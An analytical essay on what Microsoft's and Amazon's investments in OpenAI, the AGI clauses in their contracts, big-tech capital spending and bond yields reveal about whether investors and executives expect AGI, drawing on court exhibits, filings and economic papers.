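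In 2017 OpenAI asked for much more. It wanted 10,000 servers to train an AI to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Altman told Nadella the result would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, thought the project would bring Azure publicity and useful experience of working at scale, but he told Nadella that the cost made it a "non-starter". OpenAI took the project to Google.

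In emails from January 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited the lab a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Altman offered to work with the Xbox games division and share OpenAI's technology in return for more sponsorship, but Scott told Nadella he wasn't sure what Microsoft would get out of it, according to Windows Central. Scott did worry that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Azure on the way out.

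These emails are evidence that Microsoft executives were mildly afraid of losing out to Amazon, but not enough to give OpenAI the discounts it wanted. Sherwood News reports that those discounts were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the executives must have valued OpenAI's goodwill at less than that. Nobody in the thread argued that OpenAI would be a good financial investment or was close to AGI. In 2018 OpenAI was still asking for sponsorship, not selling shares, so the offer Microsoft refused that year was different from the one it accepted when it invested $1 billion in 2019.

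### Why Microsoft invested in 2019

In an email to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, Scott wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss AI labs' work while they were competing to win games. Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), the released copy of the exchange, gives an unusually concrete account of why he changed his mind. Even with Google's design to work from, Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of the large version of BERT, Google's language model, because Microsoft's infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft began, so it had a year's head start in putting BERT into products and moving on to bigger models.

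Scott could already see the effects. One of Microsoft's measures for comparing the two companies' search engines had jumped by 10 percentage points in Google's favour, and Gmail's sentence completion was getting "scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning, and that the size of the gap made him "very, very worried". Nadella copied in Amy Hood, the finance chief, and replied that the email explained why he wanted to "do this".

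The email is strong evidence of fear of a rival, now Google instead of Amazon. It is also evidence of a modest belief in capability, since Scott thought larger language models would keep improving products such as search and email. Nothing in the visible text is about AGI or what OpenAI might be worth, but most of the four pages are redacted, so those subjects could be in the redacted parts. Scott also had a reason to make the threat from Google sound as serious as he could, because he was writing to Gates, who had doubts about the investment.

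Scott and Hood sent the board a confidential memo the same month, asking it to approve $1 billion. They again cited the threat from Google, with Microsoft "scrambling to replicate" its rival's results, and Scott wrote in an appendix that "gaps in experience and talent" would make an independent programme slow and risky. According to GeekWire, which reported the memo from the trial, Scott also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure so that Microsoft could learn from a customer's demands what kind of data centres to build, as Google already did from its own researchers.

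That argument depends on a belief that demand for AI computing would grow. It also includes a benefit that Microsoft would keep if OpenAI failed, since Microsoft would still know how to build the machines. The two companies had built their first AI supercomputer together within six months of the deal. Readers can therefore subtract the value of that experience from the cost of the investment.

Hood also expected the largest financial gain to come from Azure revenue, but only if OpenAI succeeded. Her July 2019 email therefore combines two beliefs that Scott's workload argument separates.

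Gates disagreed with the plan to invest in OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported Nadella's recollection that Gates had told him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars". Nadella introduced this with "I think", and he was telling the story six years later, when it flattered him. In his deposition, he said more plainly that Gates wanted Microsoft to "just do our own". In both accounts Gates doubted the investment but still thought AI was important, since he proposed that Microsoft build the same kind of technology itself. Nadella also recalled that it was "not that hard" to persuade people that the area mattered. So executives who agreed about AI disagreed about whether to invest in a lab, and an outsider who saw only the investment would not have known how narrow the disagreement was.

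The contract also gave Microsoft an effective veto that outsiders couldn't see. According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019, "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change in the company's structure, needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft had this power because it had supplied 85% of the partners' money. The veto proved valuable in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to become a public benefit corporation and a funding round led by SoftBank depended on the change.

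### The IBM email, the board memo and the $25 billion estimate

In April 2022, as Microsoft was preparing to put another $10 billion into OpenAI, Nadella emailed colleagues that he didn't want OpenAI to do to Microsoft what Microsoft had done to IBM. The email came up in his cross-examination, GeekWire reported. IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier, and Microsoft ended up with most of the lasting profit.

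The comparison would have made little sense unless Nadella thought OpenAI might become enormously valuable. The email is therefore the best early evidence in the record of belief in the lab itself, and because he wrote it seven months before ChatGPT came out, hindsight can't explain it. It is evidence that he took the possibility seriously, but not of how likely he thought it was. It is also evidence that he feared falling behind, unusually, a company that Microsoft was funding.

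Microsoft bargained for rights to OpenAI's technology, which would have calmed that fear. Giving OpenAI more money would not have, because it would have deepened Microsoft's dependence. The 2023 agreement widened Microsoft's access to OpenAI's work, gave it exclusive rights to commercialise the technology and allowed it to place 20 engineers inside the lab, as Luciano-Adams reported. Nadella acknowledged that one in ten of OpenAI's engineers would then be a Microsoft employee. These terms support the email, because a chief executive with IBM in mind would have asked for them.

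The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* goes much further, calling the investment a "survival bet" by a chief executive who thought his company would become irrelevant without it. The email doesn't support that. Microsoft made about $73 billion in profit in the year to June 2022, so $10 billion was less than two months' profit, and an executive can use a frightening comparison to argue for better contract terms without expecting his company to collapse.

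Nadella's testimony about what Microsoft gave up is more useful. He called the decision a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to take scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. That sacrifice, on top of the $10 billion, is a reason to think Microsoft's leaders were more convinced in 2023 than the money alone would indicate.

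In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board the memo that gave the $92 billion limit on Microsoft's return. The memo is evidence that the directors were weighing a financial return as well as the strategic benefits, so it is relevant to whether they believed the stake would gain in value. It doesn't show how likely they thought the full payment was, and no probability estimate from Smith has come out in court.

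A crisis that November gave a better indication of what OpenAI was worth to Microsoft. OpenAI's board fired Altman on a Friday, most of the staff threatened to leave, and by the next evening Microsoft had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary to employ them. Its executives estimated that hiring everyone and matching the shares they stood to lose would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella later confirmed the figure in a deposition and said the worst outcome would have been for the staff to "go to our competition".

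The $25 billion estimate was almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. It concerns the team almost entirely apart from the shares, because a mass departure would have wrecked the value of Microsoft's stake. It is the clearest evidence in the record that fear of rivals could justify a very large sum. But Microsoft never had to pay it. Microsoft may have been more willing to make the offer than to pay for it, because the public offer of jobs also put pressure on OpenAI's board to take Altman back. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to fire him, testified that the offer changed the directors' calculations.

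Nadella testified in May 2026 that the return on the investment could just as easily have been zero. That is compatible with a 10% or a 90% chance of success, so it rules out only certainty and supports none of the four beliefs. His claim that nobody else was willing to sponsor OpenAI is easier to check. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the partners' money, other investors had put in nearly $180 million. They included Vinod Khosla and, according to Scott's testimony, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Nadella was right only if he meant that nobody else was offering as much as Microsoft.

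### Who chose the documents

Musk's lawyers selected most of these exhibits to help prove that Microsoft had knowingly profited from the betrayal of a charity. The exhibit they pressed hardest, a 2018 email in which Scott wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its plans to make a profit, has almost nothing to do with what Microsoft expected to earn. They had good reason to publish emails about money and competition, and little reason to publish one in which a Microsoft executive argued sincerely that AGI was coming and would benefit everyone. The near absence of AGI from the record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

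Scott's email about Google became public by a different route, the Justice Department's case against Google (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Its exhibit number suggests that Google's lawyers introduced it. They wanted to show that Microsoft's weakness in search was its own fault, so they too had a reason to pick a document about falling behind. Still, two sets of lawyers with different aims chose documents that give consistent accounts, and Scott repeated his account under oath in 2026. Fear of Google was almost certainly a motive in 2019, though probably not the only one.

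Professional valuations can be just as biased. When Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated the 2025 restructuring, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Investors were soon buying shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Morgan Stanley's low figure is weak evidence that Microsoft doubted OpenAI, because Microsoft was exchanging a claim to a capped sum for a percentage of the company, and a lower valuation would have given it a higher percentage. A $50 billion claim would convert to 41% of OpenAI at a valuation of $122 billion, but only 14% at $353 billion.

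Everything the executives said in court came after the investment had succeeded. The outcome affects which stories people tell as well as how they tell them. If OpenAI had failed, Gates's warning would now embarrass Nadella, and he would be unlikely to bring it up in an interview. The emails from 2018, 2019 and 2022 deserve more weight because their writers didn't know how the investment would turn out.

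We also can't safely infer the other investors' motives from Microsoft's. In 2019 Microsoft was years behind and needed a partner. Its position was much closer to Amazon's in 2023 than to Google's, since Google already had DeepMind when it invested in Anthropic. No court has released a comparable set of emails from Amazon, Google or Nvidia. The anonymous documents in the FTC's study show some of the same motives, including wanting a large cloud customer and being afraid to wait for in-house models, so Microsoft's reasons weren't unique. But neither the Microsoft emails nor the FTC documents cover the much larger investments of 2026.

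### What Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI reached AGI

Contracts have an advantage over emails as evidence because both sides agreed to be bound by the wording. For nearly seven years, the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI included terms on AGI, which commentators often cite as proof that both companies expected AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces changes to the terms through the companies' public statements.

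| Agreement | Test for AGI | What Microsoft would lose | What Microsoft would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A declaration by OpenAI's board | Rights to later technology | Its licence to earlier technology |
| 2023 | Reportedly, systems able to earn about $100bn of profit | Rights to later technology | Its licence to earlier technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's declaration, confirmed by an expert panel | Exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and access to research methods | Models and products through 2032, and its shares |
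| April 2026 | None | Nothing | A non-exclusive licence through 2032, a capped revenue share through 2030, and its shares |

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" through Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft would therefore have lost access to new models just when they became most valuable. The definition was also vague, and OpenAI's board would have decided when the models met it, so a board that wanted to escape the contract could have declared that they did.

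The 2023 agreement made it harder for OpenAI to cut Microsoft off on the grounds that it had achieved AGI. Willison quotes a report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Microsoft's $92 billion would have made up most of that, so OpenAI could hardly have cut Microsoft off before it could pay Microsoft in full.

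Under that definition, AGI was mainly a financial test. A model able to do most human jobs could fail if competition forced OpenAI to sell it at close to cost, while a very popular product with unremarkable abilities might pass. The clause is therefore evidence that Microsoft cared about getting paid, but weak evidence of which abilities anyone expected AI to have. The threshold also required only that systems be able to earn the profit, not that OpenAI had already earned it, so the two companies could still have disagreed about a forecast.

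The published accounts of the 2023 terms don't quite agree. Luciano-Adams reported that Musk's lawyer described Microsoft's expanded access as including AGI, but OpenAI (2025) presented access to post-AGI models as new in the October 2025 agreement. OpenAI was a party to the contract, so its account is safer to rely on. The lawyer may have meant that, under a profit-based test for AGI, Microsoft would keep receiving models that most people would already call AGI.

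The October 2025 agreement reduced what Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI declared AGI, and it required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. It would still lose its exclusive rights once the panel verified AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

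Microsoft would also have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue once the panel verified AGI, but its new stake would have offset part of that loss. Ignoring tax, each dollar OpenAI no longer had to pay Microsoft would have added a dollar to OpenAI's profit. About 27 cents of that would have belonged to Microsoft through its 27% stake, and the rest to OpenAI's other owners.

On 27 February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged. Two months later they revised their agreement, and GeekWire reported that they had removed the AGI clause, which could have cut Microsoft off. The announcement (Microsoft, 2026) didn't mention AGI, but it said OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison also took this wording to mean that the clause was gone. OpenAI's payments stayed at the same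 percentage but were now subject to a total limit, which The Information put at $38 billion. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share.

### Bargaining over an event without expecting it

A clause about AGI is good evidence that the parties thought AGI was worth bargaining over, but not that they thought it likely. Suppose a declaration of AGI would move $50 billion of value from Microsoft to OpenAI, and that negotiating a clause about it costs $50 million in legal fees and delay. The clause is worth negotiating if the chance of AGI during the contract is above 0.1%. Merger contracts routinely cover wars and natural disasters for the same reason.

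The clause might even be a sign that the investor was sceptical. Suppose, using invented numbers, that post-AGI technology would be worth $50 billion, and that OpenAI thought there was a 40% chance of AGI while Microsoft thought there was a 2% chance. OpenAI would value the right to keep the technology at $20 billion, while giving it up would cost Microsoft only $1 billion on average. Both would gain if Microsoft conceded the clause in return for something worth between those amounts, such as a higher cap on its profits. Shum's failure to see any AGI breakthrough and Hood's attention to Azure revenue make it plausible that Microsoft gave up the technology for little in return in 2019 because few of its executives expected it to exist.

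Changes to a clause are more informative than its presence, but a change can have several explanations. By October 2025 Microsoft had fought for and won rights to models built after AGI. It may have come to think AGI more likely, or it may only have had more to lose, since OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. If the value at stake had grown from $50 billion to $500 billion, an unchanged 2% chance of losing it would have raised Microsoft's expected loss from $1 billion to $10 billion. Microsoft could therefore have bargained much harder without revising its view of AGI. It may also have worried less about AGI than about OpenAI declaring it early, a risk that an independent panel addresses.

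Dropping the clause is just as ambiguous. Suppose Microsoft was due $8 billion a year from OpenAI's revenue share for five years, with payments ending early if the panel verified AGI. If Microsoft put the chance of that at 15% a year, it could expect about $25 billion of the $40 billion, so a guarantee of full payment would be worth about $15 billion. At 1% a year, the guarantee would be worth only about $1.2 billion. Microsoft would therefore have given up much more to remove the clause if it believed AGI was near. It did give up its exclusive rights in the same negotiation, but OpenAI had its own reasons to end that exclusivity, Microsoft got other concessions, and both sides were negotiating under the threat of a legal fight over Amazon. Because so many terms changed at once, outsiders can't work out how much Microsoft gave up for the guarantee.

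Altman's public explanation suggests that AGI clauses can disappear from contracts even when the parties still take AGI seriously. In CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026), he said that OpenAI now thought of AGI as "like a near term thing" and so wasn't signing new deals that stop when it arrives. A company that expects AGI within a few years can't plan around a partnership that would end with it. Altman was, however, speaking for a company selling shares, on the day in February when it announced $110 billion of new investment.

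### The condition on Amazon's $35 billion

Two days before Amazon and OpenAI announced their deal, The Information reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment might depend on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching an AGI milestone. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) repeated the report but cautioned that the companies were still negotiating. By the end of March, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, described the money as "contingent on" a listing or AGI, without that caveat.

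Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter it filed with the SEC, confirms the listing trigger but not the AGI condition. The other trigger in the letter is a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon must buy all the remaining shares within five business days of receiving notice. The companies blacked out the definition of this event, and the visible text doesn't mention AGI. The AGI condition therefore rests on anonymous sources, who may well be right, since they described the $15 billion, the $35 billion and the listing trigger correctly before the companies published them.

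Altman's remark to CNBC doesn't settle whether the Amazon deal had an AGI clause, though GeekWire took it as a sign that there was none. He ruled out deals that stop at AGI, but the reported Amazon clause would release money when OpenAI reached AGI.

If the report is right, agreeing to the clause committed Amazon to very little. Amazon already had the option to buy the shares at February's price at any time, so if AGI sent their value soaring, it would have bought them without being forced to. The trigger would hurt Amazon only if OpenAI reached the milestone and the shares were worth less than Amazon had agreed to pay, perhaps because other labs had got there too. Suppose Amazon saw a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and a one-in-five chance that the shares would then have lost half their value. Its expected loss from the trigger would be 2% of $17.5 billion, or $350 million, which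 is 1% of the $35 billion commitment. Amazon could therefore have signed whether it thought AGI was close or decades away. At most, the clause is evidence that Amazon thought OpenAI's shares would probably be worth having if AGI arrived.

The visible part of the letter contains firmer evidence about Amazon's motives. Amazon's promise to buy the shares ends if its collaboration agreement with OpenAI ends, so the investment is tied to the cloud business. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told CNBC that OpenAI would be one of the "very big winners" and that the investment would yield a good return. He may have meant it, but Amazon didn't commit to the investment for the return alone.

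Amazon finished paying even though neither trigger had occurred. It paid $13.7 billion between April and June and the last $21.3 billion in July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). Its filing gave no reason. The renegotiated Microsoft contract is a likelier explanation for the July payment than OpenAI having secretly reached AGI, which a reader who knew only the press version of Amazon's contract might have inferred.

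The listing trigger may still have influenced the timing. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, reported in June that OpenAI had begun the process of going public, and many people at the time expected a listing before the end of the year. A listing would have required Amazon to buy all its remaining shares. Measured against the 2028 deadline, paying early cost Amazon about $3.4 billion in interest at 4% a year. If Amazon expected to have to pay by October, it paid only about three months early, which cost about $350 million, so it needed a much smaller reward for paying early.

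## Comparing stakes with capital spending and market prices

Amazon paid $50 billion for its OpenAI shares over the first seven months of 2026. Its capital expenditure was $78.7 billion in the third quarter alone (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). If the stakes are evidence of what Amazon expects from AI, the much larger capital spending should be evidence too.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet at $381 billion in 2025 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. The table compares their yearly figures with what three of the companies have paid for shares and notes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

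| Company | Paid for stakes in the two labs | Capital expenditure, 2023–2026 | Stakes as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $68bn | $468bn | 15% |
| Google | About $33bn | $356bn | 9% |
| Microsoft | Up to about $17bn | $312bn | 5% |

Microsoft's row is approximate, because its accounting year ends in June, and it leaves out the Anthropic shares Microsoft bought in November.

### Why the larger sum may be better evidence

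Caps and antitrust law limit how much of a lab Amazon can own, but nothing similar limits how many data centres it can build. The size of its building programme is therefore a better guide than the size of its stake to what Amazon wanted.

The spending is also large enough to strain the companies' finances, unlike Microsoft's first $1 billion for OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald. Together with Microsoft, they had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash left after capital expenditure) over the previous 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. The companies are borrowing to make up the difference. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

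Capital expenditure figures also cover companies that aren't large shareholders of OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta, for example, plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion this year.

Capital spending is the larger sum, but it is weaker evidence in other ways. It mostly reflects expected demand for computing, which is only one reason a company might buy into a lab. It also includes spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went on shops and deliveries.

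Stakes and capital expenditure aren't independent evidence either. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to use. Amazon may therefore be building data centres because of the same contracts that came with its investments, so treating the stakes and the data centres as separate signs of confidence would count some of that confidence twice.

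Totals differ between sources because companies define capital expenditure differently. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) gives $410 billion for only four companies in 2025, more than Wachter and Wachter's total for five, partly because their 2025 figure for Microsoft stops in June. Their 2026 forecast included $690 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which now looks slightly low because those companies' own forecasts totaled $720 billion to $740 billion by October.

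### What the spending implies if it breaks even

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at an investment firm, used this spending to estimate how much more productive the companies think AI has become. They assume each company invests until the last dollar earns exactly the return investors require, since stopping earlier would forgo profit and any further spending would earn too little. Under that assumption, they can infer from the amount a company spends how productive it expects the equipment to be.

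Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output Y depends on its productivity z and its stock of equipment K:

**Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)**

Each extra dollar of equipment adds less output than the one before, so companies keep buying until another dollar's worth adds just enough output to cover its yearly cost. Wachter and Wachter put that cost at 40 cents, made up of 15 cents for investors' required return and 25 cents for depreciation, the value the equipment loses each year. The extra output from a dollar of equipment depends only on the ratio of productivity (z) to equipment (K), so if productivity doubles, companies should double their equipment.

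Spending was almost flat in 2022 and 2023, so Wachter and Wachter assume that it was only replacing equipment that wore out. If a quarter wears out each year, $155 billion of replacements implies a stock of $620 billion. Suppose productivity then rises by a factor of m, and companies want a stock of $620 billion × m. In the first year they replace $155 billion of old equipment and buy another $620 billion × (m − 1). In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock, or $155 billion × m. Their spending from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars, adds up to:

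**155 + 620(m − 1) + 3 × 155m = 1,085m − 465**

Actual and forecast spending for those four years totals $2,452 billion, so m is about 2.7. The companies have been spending as if AI-sector productivity had risen 2.7-fold. The result doesn't depend on the 15% required return, because that return affects the desired stock of equipment equally before and after the rise.

The factor depends on how fast equipment wears out and on spending that hasn't happened yet. At a depreciation rate of 15%, it falls to about 2.2. The 2027 estimate of $1,090 billion makes up 44% of the total, and no company had published a forecast for that year. Repeating the sum for three years, without 2027, gives a factor of about 2.0. The 2027 estimate now looks plausible, though, since Amazon has said it will spend "meaningfully more" that year and Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend as much as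 $1,163 billion.

Wachter and Wachter then ask what would happen if AI made more jumps of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of another jump in 2029 and a separate 50% chance in 2030, which gives three scenarios.

| Scenario | Chance | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: no further jump | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative: one more jump | 50% | 20% | 19% |
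| "Singularity": two more jumps | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The extra output comes on top of ordinary growth, and the AI sector started at about 3% of output. Weighting the scenarios by their probabilities gives an average of about 26% extra GDP.

Only the moderate scenario follows from the spending. Wachter and Wachter set the probability of a jump at 50% because that represents the greatest uncertainty about whether one happens. If they had chosen 10%, the companies' spending through 2027 would have been the same, but the average would have fallen to about 9%. The 58% figure therefore mostly reflects the assumed probability rather than the investment data.

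Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending implies a 5% gain only if the managers are right, and that companies can be too optimistic together. Companies in an arms race may also spend to avoid losing customers, and under the break-even assumption that spending would be misread as a sign of higher productivity. To test whether a race could explain the result, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it were the only survivor. The factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so each company would still need a large rise in productivity. But the five companies can't all be the only survivor, so the test can't rule out that they are overbuilding together.

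The 2.7 figure may also be too low, because cautious managers may invest less than they should and a company with little competition may limit investment to keep prices high.

### Do the cloud companies expect AGI?

A simpler sum uses the same figures. A stock of $620 billion that grows 2.7-fold becomes about $1.67 trillion of equipment by the end of 2027. Its owners need a 15% return and lose 25% of its value each year:

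**(15% + 25%) × $1.67 trillion = about $667 billion a year**

That has to be profit after power, staff and other running costs. If cloud companies and labs together can keep a third of what AI saves their customers, those customers would need to save about $2 trillion a year. If AI could help with US work that costs $8.5 trillion a year in wages, it would have to save nearly a quarter of that. Some commentators conclude that the finance departments of the largest technology companies must expect AGI soon, because they think no lesser technology could save so much.

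The conclusion doesn't follow, partly because the $667 billion isn't all new. The same calculation for the original $620 billion of equipment gives $248 billion a year, which the companies were presumably already earning from advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services. They therefore need about $419 billion more a year. Their customers are also spread around the world, so US wages don't have to supply all of it.

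Amazon's Andy Jassy thinks ordinary business demand could supply much of the extra amount. On Amazon's October earnings call, he said its cloud business could reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue in five to ten years. The business sold $46 billion in the third quarter, or $184 billion a year, so it would have to grow by 18% a year to get there in ten years or 40% a year to get there in five. It grew by 39% over the past year. If it kept 40 cents of each dollar before depreciation, $1 trillion of revenue would bring in $400 billion, nearly the whole extra amount for all five companies. Jassy was defending a spending plan that investors disliked, so the forecast is probably optimistic. But it is a forecast of computing sales, and Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026) quotes him attributing it to businesses' growing use of AI models and demand for Amazon's cloud.

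Fitzgerald counted how often executives mentioned superintelligence on the same round of calls and found no mentions by Amazon or Google. This is only weak evidence that the two companies don't expect it. Executives choose their words carefully with shareholders, and Meta has named its AI group Superintelligence Labs.

Servers also wear out quickly, so the companies don't need to forecast very far ahead. About 65% of Google's technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. A company buying a server in 2027 has to believe customers will want it until about 2033, and it can stop buying more if demand disappoints. The other 35% went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. Google had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it couldn't stop buying quickly.

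Longer lifetimes also reduce the yearly bill. If all the equipment lasted as long as Google expects its own to, depreciation would be about 13% a year instead of 25%, and the bill would fall to roughly $570 billion, even after counting the extra equipment still in use. Google could be too optimistic. In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI.

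The argument that only AGI could justify AI capital spending was stronger when the labs had less revenue. In 2025, dcahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the data centres then being proposed. At the time, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $12 billion a year and Anthropic's at more than $5 billion. They have since reached about $50 billion and $68 billion. Even in 2025, dcahn made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed more interested in getting customers to adopt existing models.

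A company that expected AGI would still need a reason to think it could profit. In the late 1990s, investors paid for huge networks of fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to soar. They were right about the traffic, but so many companies laid cable that prices collapsed. If traffic grows tenfold while the price of carrying it falls by 95%, revenue halves. Global Crossing, one of the largest of these companies, went bankrupt in 2002.

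Cloud companies could lose money in the same way if several of them rent out similar chips to labs with similar models, though their customers might still benefit. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a boom in which optimistic investors fund new equipment. If the correction comes late enough, the economy keeps using that equipment after share prices fall, and wages end up higher. So heavy spending can be a mistake for investors even if AI succeeds, and it doesn't need AGI to arrive to be sensible.

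### What interest rates imply

Shareholders seem less convinced than managers. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on the first trading day after its third-quarter results, according to LaC News24. Amazon's fell too, after it spent about $20 billion more than analysts had expected.

Share prices are hard to interpret because transformative AI could push them either way. It might raise companies' future profits, but it might also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. Investors who feared that AI would cause human extinction would also value future profits less. For these reasons, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) looks at interest rates instead.

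They argue that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases lenders become scarce and borrowers have to pay more. A standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) includes both effects:

**r = ρ + θg + d**

Here ρ measures people's impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer, and d is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3% with ordinary growth of 2% a year. It is 31% with growth of 30% a year, Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI.

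If investors expected much faster growth, long-term bond yields would rise before it began. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30% 20 years from now, a 30-year bond would have to pay about 12% a year today. Wachter and Wachter put the real yield on 30-year US government bonds at 2.7% in May 2026, which is close to what the formula gives for ordinary growth.

Chow and colleagues tested whether real interest rates rise with expected growth, using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They found similar results with professional forecasters' inflation expectations in 89 countries. The bond data cover only a few decades, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily, and none of them includes growth close to 30%.

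In an earlier post on the same idea, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, an investor who recognized this could make a lot of money by betting against long-term bonds. A 30-year bond that pays everything at maturity loses about half its value if its yield rises from 2.7% to 5%, and the investor would gain about as much.

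Low rates are much better evidence against investors being certain of much faster growth than against their seeing a modest chance of it. In the example, suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% in 20 years and otherwise expect 2% forever. The 30-year yield rises only from 3.0% to 3.3%, because the bond keeps its full value in the other 90% of cases. A 50% chance raises it only to about 5.1%. Inflation forecasts, government borrowing and central banks' decisions can easily move yields by 0.3 percentage points, so traders might see a 10% chance of the jump without anyone noticing it in prices.

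Critics also question whether the formula fits AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly brings new kinds of products, for example, people may still want to save for them, so interest rates need not rise.

A second objection is that the gains from AGI may go mainly to people who own shares. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human work and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may lose wages and want to save more. The extra return that investors require for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. If Maresca is right, investors could expect AGI while long-term bond yields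 stay low, and the test that Chow and colleagues proposed would fail. But this is a theoretical result, and growth of 11% is far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues considered.

### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tries to isolate AI's effect by measuring how yields moved when labs released new models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds for 15 or 30 trading days before and after each release.

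Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13.

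The table gives the probability of movements at least as large as those observed if release dates were unrelated to yields, corrected for testing many bonds at once. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

| Releases | 15 days on each side | 30 days on each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 that brought the forecast closer | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | 0.976 | 0.744 |

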